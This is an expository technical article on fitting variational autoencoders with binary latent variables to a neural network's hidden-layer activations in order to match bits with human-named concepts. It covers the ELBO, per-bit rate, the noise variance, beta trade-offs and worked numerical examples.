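# Recovering Named Human Concepts from Neural Network Hidden Layers with Discrete Latent Models

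## What it means to fit a discrete model to a hidden layer

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the list before it, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Their numbers represent what the network has extracted from the input so far, but they are unlabelled, so we can't tell just by looking at the 31st number in a list whether it relates to eyeglasses, the past tense, or something no language has a word for.

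Interpretability research studies how trained networks work internally. One of its methods for connecting such numbers with words is to train a second model on them. This model has to describe each list of numbers with a fixed set of yes/no variables, and researchers then check whether these variables correspond to properties that people can name. The weights of the network under study, called the target network, stay frozen throughout.

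### Activations and named concepts

An activation is the vector $h$ that a hidden layer of the target network produces for one input. Gat, Lorberbom and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Space Explanation by Intervention*, worked with a classifier that labels photographs of faces as smiling or not smiling. The photographs came from CelebA, a public dataset with 40 yes/no labels per face. The classifier has six convolutional layers, which respond to local patterns in the image, followed by two fully connected layers. Gat and colleagues took the output of the first fully connected layer as $h$, and the second fully connected layer computes the classification from it.

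A language model produces far more vectors per input, because it splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for every token at every layer. Each vector reflects the preceding text as well as the token itself. In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran 262,144 sentences through Llama 3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, and collected each layer's vectors at token positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024.

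A named concept is a property that people have a word for and can label as present or absent, such as "eyeglasses". For images, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, merged several labelled collections into a set of more than a thousand concepts, ranging from scenes and objects to textures and colours, each tied to an English word. For text, *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) gives topic, sentiment, syntactic role and tense as examples, and treats each as a latent variable, which is a quantity in a model that is assumed to underlie the data but is not observed directly.

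Fitting a second model to $h$ is more complicated than looking for concepts in its individual numbers, but a fitted model can choose the directions along which it reads the layer. Bau and colleagues tested how much the directions matter using the 256 units of the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. When they randomly rotated the layer's 256-dimensional space, the number of distinct concepts that matched a single unit fell by 80 percent, even though a rotation destroys no information, since the next layer could undo it. The network's own units beat random directions in this test, but they may not be the best ones available, and most units in language models respond to several unrelated things.

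### Autoencoders with a binary middle

An autoencoder is a pair of networks trained together to reproduce their input. The encoder turns the input into a latent description, usually a more compact one, and the decoder tries to rebuild the input from that description alone. In a variational autoencoder, as Jeffares and Liu (2025) explain in *An Introduction to Discrete Variational Autoencoders*, the encoder outputs a probability distribution over the latent variables instead of one fixed description, and the decoder works from a sample. Most variational autoencoders use Gaussian distributions, which makes the latent variables real numbers. The discrete version that matters here uses Bernoulli variables, which are coin flips with an adjustable bias:

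$$z_k \sim \text{Bernoulli}(\pi_k(h)), \quad k = 1, \dots, K, \qquad \hat{h} = \text{decoder}(z_1, \dots, z_K).$$

Here each $z_k$ is a bit, and the full list $z$ is the code for the activation $h$. The encoder gives bit $k$ a probability $\pi_k(h)$ of being on, and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstructed activation. The model also has a prior probability $\rho_k$ that bit $k$ is on, which doesn't depend on the activation. Forty bits allow $2^{40}$ codes, about a trillion, though a trained model will use only a small fraction of them.

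Some discrete models of a hidden layer are not variational. Cho and colleagues use no probabilities. Their encoder computes a weighted sum for each bit and turns the bit on if the sum is zero or more. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) uses a codebook, which is a learned list of vectors, and assigns each activation to the nearest entry. A codebook with $K$ entries allows $K$ descriptions of an activation, compared with $2^K$ for $K$ bits, and an entry has no parts that can be switched separately.

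### The procedure in four stages

Researchers first run a set of inputs through the frozen target network and record the activations of one layer. This gives them a table with a row for each input (or token) and a column for each number in $h$. Their choice of inputs and layer limits which concepts they can find later. A concept that never varies in the inputs cannot show up in the table, and neither can one that earlier layers have discarded. Gat and colleagues chose the last hidden layer, reasoning that it mainly holds information about the label.

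The encoder and decoder are then trained on the table, which also yields a code for every row. The usual objective, the evidence lower bound (ELBO), rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes the amount of information in the code. Training uses no labels, so if a bit later turns out to track smiling, it was not explicitly trained to do so.

The matching stage assigns names by comparing the codes with human labels for the same inputs. It produces a list of pairs, such as bit 12 with "smiling", each with a score for how well the two agree. Some bits and some concepts usually remain unmatched. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) gives this order (activations, then features, then concepts) as the general unsupervised recipe, and contrasts it with methods that start from inputs chosen to exhibit a concept. Gat and colleagues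 trained an image generator to turn decoded activations into pictures and let the viewer name the concepts, instead of matching codes to labels.

In the last stage, the intervention, a researcher flips one bit in the code of an activation, decodes the new code and feeds the decoded activation to the remaining layers of the target network. The result is a change in the output, for instance a lower probability of "smiling". The proper baseline for measuring this change is the output for the decoded but unedited code, because decoding alone slightly alters the activation. Comparing with the output for the original $h$ would mix that error with the effect of the flip.

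Another test is to change the input and see which bits change. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute, such as a bird whose belly is plain in one and striped in the other, and checked whether the matching latent variables switched in the right direction. This tests whether a variable responds to the concept, while flipping a bit tests whether that bit affects the output.

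### Reasons for and against bits

Many words, such as the CelebA face label "smiling", either apply or do not, so a yes/no variable can be compared with the label directly. A real-valued variable needs a cut-off first. Bau and colleagues set theirs so that each unit counted as on at only 0.5 percent of image positions, while Klotz and colleagues count a variable as on whenever it exceeds zero. Both rules are reasonable, but they could give different matches. A variational model still requires rounding $\pi_k(h)$ to get a single code, but its decoder has learned to work from zeros and ones, so the cut-off is part of the fitted model and nobody can adjust it after seeing the labels.

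A feature's meaning can also depend on how strongly it fires. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) show a feature of a small language model that fires inside Python docstrings when its activation is in the top 70% of its range, and in all sorts of text when it is weaker. A label based on the strongest examples would be wrong for the weaker ones. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) states that fully understanding a feature requires either explaining why it was as strong as it was or claiming that its strength doesn't matter. A bit is either on or off, so it has no strength to explain, and the only way to intervene on it is to flip it.

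However, much of what people notice is graded, including size, brightness and sentiment. A review, for example, can be lukewarm, pleased or ecstatic. Even CelebA's labels include "big nose" and "big lips", which required annotators to divide a continuum, and they would disagree about some faces. If the target network's hidden layer contains a graded quantity, one bit can only split it into two ranges.

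Small language models trained on Python code with most of their weights set to zero provide some direct evidence on both sides. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports an experiment that forced every unit in a circuit to take one of two values and measured the loss on simple coding tasks. This often worked, though the results were noisy. One exception was a unit with three meaningful values, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list. Other exceptions were units whose values grew steadily over the length of the text, so that recent tokens received more attention. Two bits, "inside a list" and "inside a nested list", can represent the three-valued unit, and both would have sensible names. A binary code can only approximate steady growth as a series of steps, with no natural place to put the boundaries between them.

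Quirke and colleagues found that forcing features to zero or one raised the reconstruction error and produced more features that fire on a very large share of tokens and are hard to interpret. They suspect that information once held in weak activations had moved into these features.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and models of raw inputs

Three other methods look similar and answer somewhat different questions.

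| Method | Training data | Description it gives | What a match with a concept is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary latent model of a hidden layer | Activations | A code of bits | The layer |
| Supervised probe | Activations and labels | A prediction of one chosen property | The layer |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | A few active features, each with a strength | The layer |
| Discrete autoencoder on raw inputs | Images or text | A discrete code | The data; no target network takes part |

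A probe is a classifier that predicts a labelled property from activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of reading parts of speech from the hidden vectors of a network built for sentiment analysis. A probe needs labels before training, so it can find only properties that someone chose to label. A high score may also reflect what the probe itself learned rather than what the activations encode. Belinkov describes control experiments in which Hewitt and Liang scrambled the labels and found that complex probes could still score well by memorising them. A binary latent model is trained without labels, so it cannot memorise them. However, when a model has thousands of latent variables, each concept has many chances to match one by luck. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score that an untrained model achieves.

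Sparse autoencoders are the method most similar to discrete latent models, and are currently more common. They also train on activations without labels. They typically have more features than $h$ has entries, allow only a few to be active at once, and reconstruct $h$ as a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Converting those strengths to zeros and ones after training makes them comparable with labels, but discards the magnitudes the decoder relied on. A model with a binary code learns to reconstruct $h$ without those magnitudes during training.

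Jeffares and Liu present discrete autoencoders in their usual setting, where the model trains on data such as images or text. If a bit in such a model closely matched "eyeglasses", the match would show that eyeglasses are a conspicuous regularity in photographs of faces, but it would not show anything about a classifier. A weaker form of this problem applies to hidden layers because, as Belinkov notes, even networks with random weights preserve much of the structure of their inputs. Researchers who attribute a concept to what the target network learned should therefore compare their results with those from an untrained copy.

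### Three claims to keep apart

If bit 12 agrees with the label "smiling" on nearly every new photograph, then the concept is readable from the layer, meaning that a rule, here the encoder's, predicts the label from $h$. This shows that $h$ contains information about the label, whether or not later layers use it.

The network uses the concept if this information affects the output. Belinkov asks whether the original model uses what the probe discovered. He cites a study he did with Ravichander and Hovy, in which every training example had the same value of some property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the hidden vectors. Philosophers of language technology make a similar distinction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria that Harding proposed in 2023, one of which requires that the system use the information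 about a property to perform its task.

The remaining claim is that the network itself represents the concept discretely, meaning that its activations fall into two separate states or that later layers respond only to which side of a threshold an activation is on. A fitted model with binary variables will return bits whether or not this is true. For example, a layer might hold a single number, such as the brightness of a photograph, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the dataset. The best one-bit reconstruction splits the range at 0.5 and decodes to 0.25 or 0.75. Its mean squared error is 1/48 and the variance of the number is 1/12, so one bit accounts for three quarters of the variance even though the number has no discrete structure. People could also accurately name the bit "bright". Finding out whether the network represents brightness discretely would require checking how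 the activations are spread and whether later layers respond to differences within each half.

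## The objective for binary latent variables

Training the encoder and decoder requires a score for how well a set of bits accounts for the recorded activations. The usual score is the probability of those activations under a model of how activations could arise from bits, and training makes this probability as high as possible.

### From bits to activations

The description has two steps. The model first draws each bit independently, turning bit $k$ on with its prior probability $\rho_k$. The decoder then converts the code into a vector $\hat h(z)$ of the same length as $h$, and random noise accounts for the difference between this vector and the activation:

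$$p(z)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\rho_k^{z_k}(1-\rho_k)^{1-z_k}, \qquad p(h\mid z)=\mathcal N\big(h;\ \hat h(z),\ \sigma^2 I\big).$$

The second expression is a Gaussian distribution centred on the decoder's output, with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in each of the $D$ entries of $h$. *Direct Evolutionary Optimization of Variational Autoencoders With Binary Latents* (Guiraud, Drefs and Lücke, 2020) uses this model for tasks such as removing noise from images. The noise in the model stands for everything in $h$ that the bits leave out, so the target network itself can be deterministic, computing the same $h$ every time it is given the same photograph.

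The probability of an activation (strictly, its density) is a sum over every code that could have produced it:

$$p(h)=\sum_{z\in\{0,1\}^K}p(z)\,p(h\mid z).$$

Each term in the sum requires one run of the decoder. Three bits need eight runs, which is practical, but with forty bits a single activation would take almost 13 days at a million runs a second. Niculae, Corro and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks*, recommend implementing the full sum as a test even when the real problem is too large for it.

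### The encoder and the lower bound

The same sum stands in the way of working backwards from an activation to its code. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code given an activation is $p(z\mid h)=p(z)\,p(h\mid z)/p(h)$, which has $p(h)$ in the denominator. This distribution is the true posterior, and the encoder is an affordable approximation to it:

$$q(z\mid h)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(h)^{z_k}\big(1-\pi_k(h)\big)^{1-z_k}.$$

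An encoder of this form is factorised, meaning that it treats the bits as independent given $h$. *Pairwise Supervised Hashing with Bernoulli Variational Auto-Encoder and Self-Control Gradient Estimator* (Dadaneh, Boluki and colleagues, 2020) uses one to give documents short binary codes for fast search. Its network outputs one real number per bit, which a sigmoid converts to a probability. After training, the method rounds each probability at 0.5.

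The bound follows from the fact that $p(h)=p(h,z)/p(z\mid h)$ holds for every code $z$. Taking logarithms, multiplying and dividing by $q(z\mid h)$, and averaging over codes drawn from the encoder gives

$$\ln p(h)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_{q}\!\left[\ln\frac{p(h,z)}{q(z\mid h)}\right]}_{\text{ELBO}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_{q}\!\left[\ln\frac{q(z\mid h)}{p(z\mid h)}\right]}_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z\mid h)\,\|\,p(z\mid h))}.$$

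The averaging leaves the left side unchanged because $\ln p(h)$ doesn't depend on $z$. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the encoder from the true posterior. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The ELBO is therefore at most $\ln p(h)$, and the gap between them equals this divergence. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) calls this gap "tightness".

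Nobody can compute the gap for a large model, since it contains the true posterior, but the ELBO itself is manageable. Writing $p(h,z)$ as $p(z)\,p(h\mid z)$ splits it into two parts:

$$\text{ELBO}=\mathbb E_q\big[\ln p(h\mid z)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid h)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

We can estimate the first part from a few codes sampled from the encoder, although computing gradients through those samples requires additional techniques. The second part, the rate, compares the encoder with the prior, rather than with the posterior as the gap does.

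### The rate of one bit

Because the encoder and the prior both treat the bits as independent, the rate is a sum with one term per bit:

$$R_k=\pi_k\ln\frac{\pi_k}{\rho_k}+(1-\pi_k)\ln\frac{1-\pi_k}{1-\rho_k}.$$

The KL term is measured in nats, and dividing by $\ln 2\approx 0.693$ converts it to bits of information. A latent bit contributes zero when the encoder's probability equals the prior, because the activation then gives no information about it. With $\rho_k=0.5$, a latent bit that is definitely on or definitely off contributes 0.69 nats, or one bit of information.

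For a rare concept, the prior makes a large difference to the rate. Suppose eyeglasses appear in 5 percent of photographs and the encoder is always certain whether they are present. With $\rho_k=0.05$, the bit's rate is 3.00 nats when it is on and 0.05 when it is off, which averages to 0.20 per photograph. With $\rho_k=0.5$, the rate is 0.69 for every photograph. Guiraud and colleagues learn the priors from the data by setting each $\rho_k$ to the average probability that the bit is on, which minimises the average rate.

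### The noise variance as an exchange rate

The logarithm of the Gaussian is

$$\ln p(h\mid z)=-\frac{\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac D2\ln(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

Only the first term depends on the code. It equals the squared reconstruction error divided by $2\sigma^2$, so reducing the squared error by $2\sigma^2$ offsets one nat of rate. Using 0.69 nats on a bit raises the ELBO only if it lowers the expected squared error by more than $1.39\,\sigma^2$.

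Researchers often make this choice without stating it. According to *Generative Models* (2026), a common practice is to fix the variance, for instance at 1, and train the decoder to output only the mean. *Beta-Sigma VAE* (Kim and Lee, 2024) associates the usual mean-only decoder with a variance of 1/2, which makes the first term equal to the plain squared error. When the variance is fixed, multiplying the rate by a weight $\beta$ changes the same exchange rate.

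Averaging the error over the entries of the vector instead of summing it changes $\sigma^2$ much more. Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine (2020) observe in *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders* that common implementations do this. For an activation with 2,000 entries, averaging the error while summing the rate amounts to setting $\sigma^2$ to 1,000. If each entry has a variance of about 1, the best constant guess has a total squared error of about 2,000, so even a perfect reconstruction would lower the loss by only one nat. Under a uniform prior, two fully determined bits would add more than one nat to the rate. A researcher who found few usable bits in such a model might wrongly attribute the result to the layer.

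The scale of the activations matters too, since multiplying them all by 10 requires multiplying $\sigma^2$ by 100 to keep the same exchange rate.

Another option is to learn the variance. The best value is the average squared error per entry, which both Rybkin and colleagues and Guiraud and colleagues compute directly. On images, Rybkin and colleagues found that one shared variance often worked better than a separate variance for each pixel. But Kim and Lee warn that a learned variance tends to approach zero during training, which makes the objective diverge. A model with a handful of bits should be fairly safe from this, because a few distinct reconstructions can't match thousands of real-valued vectors exactly. The risk is greater with forty bits and a flexible decoder, because there are enough codes to give every training activation its own.

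### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A layer with two units produces $h=(2.1,\,0.9)$ for one input. The model has two bits, and its decoder adds a concept vector for each bit that is on: $(2,0)$ for the first and $(0,1)$ for the second. The noise variance is 0.25, and each bit has a prior probability of 0.5 of being on. Two bits give only four codes, so the exact calculation is easy. Each code has prior probability 1/4, and its log-likelihood is $-0.45$ minus twice its squared error.

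| Code | Decoded vector | Squared error | $\ln p(h\mid z)$ | True posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 5.22 | −10.89 | 0.003% |
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.82 | −2.09 | 16.8% |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 4.42 | −9.29 | 0.01% |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0.02 | −0.49 | 83.2% |

Averaging the four likelihoods and taking the logarithm gives $\ln p(h)\approx -1.69$. No encoder can raise the ELBO above this value with the decoder and priors fixed.

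Suppose the encoder outputs the probabilities $(0.9,\,0.8)$. The expected squared error is $0.9\times 0.01+0.1\times 4.41=0.45$ in the first entry and $0.8\times 0.01+0.2\times 0.81=0.17$ in the second. The reconstruction term is therefore $-0.45-2\times 0.62=-1.69$. The KL terms for the two bits are 0.37 and 0.19 nats, so the ELBO is $-1.69-0.56=-2.25$. The table compares this encoder with one that assigns probability 1 to both bits being on, and with one that matches the true posterior.

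| Encoder probabilities | Reconstruction term | Rate | ELBO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.8) | −1.69 | 0.56 | −2.25 | 0.56 |
| (1, 1) | −0.49 | 1.39 | −1.88 | 0.18 |
| (0.9998, 0.832) | −0.76 | 0.93 | −1.69 | 0 |

In the first row, the gap equals the rate only by coincidence. The certain encoder has a higher rate than the hesitant one, but its reconstruction loss is lower by a larger amount, so it does better overall. Almost all of the hesitant encoder's gap comes from the first bit, which it leaves off 10 percent of the time, while the true posterior probability of that bit being off is about 0.015 percent.

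When the encoder is certain, a gap of 0.18 remains because of the second bit. The code $(1,0)$ is also a plausible explanation of $h$, because noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 could turn a second entry of 0 into 0.9. The true posterior gives this code a probability of 0.168, but the certain encoder gives it zero. The encoder puts all its probability on $(1,1)$, whose true posterior probability is 0.832, so the gap is $-\ln 0.832\approx 0.18$.

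The 83 percent depends on the noise variance as well as the activation. If $\sigma^2$ were 1 instead of 0.25, the true posterior probabilities of the two bits would fall to 0.90 and 0.60, with the same $h$ and concept vectors. The researcher's choice of $\sigma^2$ therefore partly determines how definite a concept looks in the encoder's output.

### When bits compete to explain an activation

In the example, a factorised encoder can match the true posterior exactly because the two concept vectors are perpendicular, so whether one bit is on doesn't affect how well the other fits. Matching the posterior is harder when the vectors overlap. Suppose both concept vectors were $(2,0)$ and the activation were also $(2,0)$. Exactly one bit should be on, but it could be either, so the true posterior gives almost 50 percent probability to each of the codes $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

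A factorised encoder can't represent "one or the other". Giving each bit a probability of 0.5 would put half the weight on the codes with both bits on or both off, which reconstruct $h$ badly. The encoder does best by choosing one of the two good codes, which leaves a gap of about 0.69. This effect is called explaining away, because once one cause accounts for an observation, the other becomes less likely. A researcher looking only at the encoder's output would see one bit firmly on and the other firmly off, with no sign that the choice was arbitrary. Because training maximises the log-likelihood minus the gap, it also favours decoders that avoid such conflicts.

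Some encoders can represent these dependencies. Rolfe (2016), in *Discrete Variational Autoencoders*, divides the bits into groups and lets the probabilities for each group depend on what the encoder sampled for earlier groups. In the example above, the first bit could be on half the time, and the second could then take the opposite value. On images of handwritten digits, adding groups improved the fit up to four groups, but going from four to eight made it worse. With such an encoder, $h$ alone no longer determines the probability of each bit in later groups.

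Guiraud and colleagues keep a short list of candidate codes for each data point instead of using an encoder network. They give each code its exact probability relative to the others on the list. The bound is then the logarithm of the sum for $p(h)$, restricted to the listed codes. In the worked example, a list containing only $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$ would reduce the gap to about 0.0002. However, the method requires a separate search for good codes for every data point, whereas an encoder network needs one pass.

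### Uniform, sparse and correlated priors

The simplest prior sets every $\rho_k$ to 0.5, as *Anomaly Detection in Aeronautics Data with Quantum-compatible Discrete Deep Generative Model* (2023) does in its formula for the rate. The rate of a bit is then $\ln 2$ minus the entropy of the encoder's probability, which measures the encoder's uncertainty about that bit. Because on and off are equally likely under this uniform prior, the objective does not prevent half the bits from being on for every input.

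A sparse prior sets $\rho_k$ well below 0.5. Guiraud and colleagues show that this is equivalent to adding a penalty of $2\sigma^2\ln\frac{1-\rho_k}{\rho_k}$ to the squared error when bit $k$ is on. With $\sigma^2=0.25$ and $\rho_k=0.05$, the penalty is 1.47. In the worked example, the first bit lowers the squared error by 4.4 and stays on, but the second lowers it by only 0.8, and its true posterior probability of being on drops from 0.83 to 0.21. The penalty helps if the second concept is rare, but it hides the concept if it is common and has a small effect on the layer.

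Some classifiers also use sparse priors. *Clarity* (2026) studies classifiers that predict through a set of concepts. It pairs a Bernoulli encoder with a sparse Bernoulli prior so that only some of the classifier's parameters are active, and its objective has a classification loss in place of the reconstruction term.

Independent priors fit poorly when concepts go together, as beards and moustaches do. In the extreme case, two bits that are each on half the time and always agree carry one bit of information between them, yet a uniform prior makes them cost two. Rolfe uses a Boltzmann machine as the prior, which gives each pair of bits a weight:

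$$p(z)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\big(z^\top W z+b^\top z\big).$$

A positive entry in $W$ makes two bits more likely to be on together, and a negative entry makes this less likely. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing $Z$ exactly requires summing over all $2^K$ codes again, so Rolfe estimates its effect on training by sampling from the prior.

In Rolfe's full model, each bit has a continuous companion variable, which is zero when the bit is off and between 0 and 1 when it is on. The decoder receives only the companions, which lets gradients pass during training. Further layers of continuous variables below these are intended to represent properties such as position and pose, so that the bits can represent the type of object.

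Rolfe trained this model directly on images, without a target network. Without labels, the prior learned well-separated clusters of codes for the types of handwritten digit, except that 3 and 5 overlapped or lay close together, as did 4 and 9. But each digit type corresponded to a whole pattern of bits, which is a weaker result than finding a single bit for "seven". The Boltzmann machine contributed little to the overall fit. Removing it lowered the test log-likelihood by between 0.09 and 0.69 nats, on datasets where the full model scored between about −80 and −98. The continuous layers could apparently make up for most of what it did.

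### Linear decoders, deep decoders and categories

A linear decoder computes $\hat h(z)=Wz+b$, so turning on a bit adds the same vector to the reconstruction for every input, and a researcher needs to study that vector only once. The sparse autoencoders in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) use the same kind of decoder, except that their features vary in strength instead of being binary.

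A deep decoder, such as the one Guiraud and colleagues use, passes the code through several layers first. It can represent more with the same number of bits, but the effect of a bit may depend on which others are on. It can even treat the code as an arbitrary number. For example, three bits could label eight kinds of object from 000 to 111, and the middle bit would then be on for four unrelated kinds that no word describes. A linear decoder can do this only if the eight average activations happen to be at the corners of a (possibly flattened) box.

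For concepts that exclude one another, such as the ten digits, one variable with ten values may work better than ten bits. Jeffares and Liu build their model from such categorical variables, with a uniform prior over the values. The rate of a variable with $M$ values is then $\ln M$ minus the entropy of the encoder's distribution, so the rate is 2.30 nats when the encoder is certain which of ten digits it sees. With ten separate bits, one per digit, the rate would be 6.93 nats under uniform priors, or 3.25 nats if each bit had a prior probability of 0.1 of being on, because the model would also have to specify that the other nine are off. Jeffares and Liu point out that the $\ln M$ term doesn't affect the gradients but counts towards the ELBO, which matters when researchers compare models with different numbers of latent variables.

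## The trade-off between reconstruction and latent structure

The reconstruction term of the ELBO rewards any bit that helps the decoder tell activations apart, whatever the difference between them is about. The rate is lowest when the encoder ignores the activation and outputs the prior probabilities every time. Researchers set the balance with a weight $\beta$ on the rate, and train the model to maximise

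$$\mathbb E_q\big[\ln p(h\mid z)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid h)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Setting $\beta=1$ gives the ELBO. With a fixed noise variance, doubling $\beta$ has the same effect on the learned bits as doubling $\sigma^2$.

### Raising beta

For a given decoder and prior, the best encoder gives each code a probability proportional to $p(z)\,p(h\mid z)^{1/\beta}$. This is the true posterior for a noise variance of $\beta\sigma^2$, so a higher $\beta$ makes the encoder's choice of code less certain. In the two-bit worked example above, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 4 has the same effect on the best encoder as raising $\sigma^2$ from 0.25 to 1. Because the decoder receives less reliable codes, training shortens the concept vectors, which makes the bits even less useful.

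At some value of $\beta$, the encoder outputs $\rho_k$ for bit $k$ whatever the activation is. The bit is then silent, which means its rate is zero and it carries no information about $h$. If every bit is silent, the decoder returns the average activation for every input. Researchers call this posterior collapse.

Training the same model at several values of $\beta$ and plotting error against rate gives a rate–error curve, as in *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents* (2026). *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) shows that $\beta$ is the slope of this curve at the point it selects, so one more nat of rate there would improve the reconstruction term by $\beta$ nats. It also shows that the average rate is an upper bound on the information the code carries about the data, so a code with a high rate may still carry little information.

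Posterior collapse can happen even at $\beta=1$. Alemi and colleagues generated data from a hidden coin flip with 70/30 odds and added noise, so that each observation carried 0.5 nats of information about the flip. They gave their model a decoder flexible enough to reproduce the data's distribution without any code. Trained on the ELBO, the model matched that distribution almost perfectly, but its rate was only 0.0002 nats, so its code carried almost no information about the coin. They then trained the same model to minimise reconstruction loss while keeping the rate near 0.5 nats. It reached 0.4999 nats, and its codes formed two clusters with about 70 and 30 percent of the probability.

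The Gaussian decoder used here for hidden layers can't fail in this way, because without a code it can only output one vector plus independent noise. If all the bits in its code stop carrying information, the likely cause is a $\beta\sigma^2$ that is too large for the layer or a fault in training. A decoder with a richer noise model, such as one with correlated noise, makes the first kind of failure possible again.

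### The three parts of the rate

Let $q(z)$ be the encoder's distribution over codes averaged over all the activations in the dataset. The average rate then splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb E_h\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid h)\|p(z)\big)\Big]=\underbrace{I(z;h)}_{\text{information about }h}+\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\Big\|\prod_k q(z_k)\Big)}_{\text{dependence among bits}}+\underbrace{\sum_k D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_k)\|p(z_k)\big)}_{\text{mismatch with the prior}}.$$

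*Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) separates the information term by multiplying and dividing by $q(z)$ inside the logarithm. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) splits the remainder into the other two terms.

The eyeglasses bit described earlier carries 0.20 nats of information, and a uniform prior adds 0.49 nats of mismatch to its rate. If two bits are each on half the time and always agree, half of their combined rate is dependence.

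Raising $\beta$ increases the penalties from both the dependence term and the information term. The dependence term could favour separate concepts, since it penalises a model for spreading "smiling" over several correlated bits. The information term penalises all the information the code carries about the activation, so giving it more weight only discards information.

Chen and colleagues tested the terms separately on images of simple shapes and synthetic faces with known factors such as position, rotation and lighting. Their score measures how much more information the best latent variable carries about a factor than the second best does. Raising the weight on dependence alone gave higher scores and a better model of the images than raising the weight on the whole rate. With a high weight on the whole rate, the penalty on information made the latent variables less useful. Removing that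 penalty made no significant difference, so it had apparently not been helping to separate the factors. These experiments used Gaussian latent variables and raw images, so they only indirectly support doing the same with bits fitted to a hidden layer.

Independent bits also may not correspond to named concepts. Suppose half the faces in a dataset have beards, and beards and moustaches are either both present or both absent in 90 percent of faces. Separate bits for "beard" and "moustache" would have a rate of 1.39 nats, of which 0.37 comes from the dependence between them. A code with one bit for "beard" and another for "exactly one of the two" contains the same information, but its bits are independent and its rate is only 1.02 nats. This second code scores better on the objective, although few people would think of "exactly one of the two" as a concept. A linear decoder rules it out, because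 the moustache's contribution to the activation is not a weighted sum of those two bits.

Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, leave $\beta$ at 1 and add a penalty on the covariances between latent variables across the dataset. The penalty is also easy to compute for bits, but it misses dependence that appears only among three or more of them. They warn that when there are more latent variables than real factors, keeping every variable active can split one attribute across several of them, so some inactive bits are no cause for concern.

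### When a bit is worth its rate

If a concept is present in a fraction $\rho$ of inputs, independently of everything else in the layer, and adds a vector $v$ to the activation when present, then a decoder without a bit for the concept minimizes the expected squared error by always adding $\rho v$. The squared error is then $(1-\rho)^2\lVert v\rVert^2$ when the concept is present and $\rho^2\lVert v\rVert^2$ when absent, which averages to $\rho(1-\rho)\lVert v\rVert^2$.

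A bit that always matches the concept removes this error. If its prior equals $\rho$, its average rate is the entropy $H(\rho)=-\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$. Adding the bit therefore improves the objective when

$$\frac{\rho(1-\rho)\,\lVert v\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}>\beta\,H(\rho).$$

| Frequency $\rho$ | Entropy in nats | Required $\lVert v\rVert^2/\sigma^2$, learned prior | Required $\lVert v\rVert^2/\sigma^2$, prior fixed at 0.5 |
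|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 5.5β | 5.5β |
| 0.05 | 0.199 | 8.4β | 29β |
| 0.01 | 0.056 | 11.3β | 140β |

A rarer concept has to move the activation further to be included in the code. With a learned prior, this requirement only doubles as the concept's frequency falls from one in two to one in a hundred. With a fixed uniform prior, it rises 25-fold, which would exclude most rare concepts.

The rule can trace a rate–error curve. In the following invented layer, $\sigma^2=1$ and three independent concepts have squared lengths $\lVert v\rVert^2$ of 8 for "smiling" (frequency 0.5), 16 for "eyeglasses" (0.05) and 30 for "hat" (0.01).

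| β | Bits still active | Rate in nats | Squared error from missing bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | smiling, eyeglasses, hat | 0.95 | 0 |
| 1.5 | eyeglasses, hat | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 2 | hat | 0.06 | 2.76 |
| 3 | none | 0 | 3.06 |

Whether a bit stays active depends on the variance it explains per nat. "Smiling" accounts for about two thirds of the variance but disappears first because its bit has a much higher rate than the other two. The curve also jumps, so a coarse set of $\beta$ values could miss the range where only some bits are active.

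The rule assumes a linear decoder, a concept independent of the others, and an encoder that either sets the bit with certainty or ignores the concept. If the encoder can also assign intermediate probabilities, the thresholds for a learned prior fall to about 4β, 6.5β and 9.4β. Between those values and the ones in the table, the best bit is only partly informative. Other variation along $v$ lowers the thresholds further because the bit can capture some of it too, but the bit then tracks the concept less closely.

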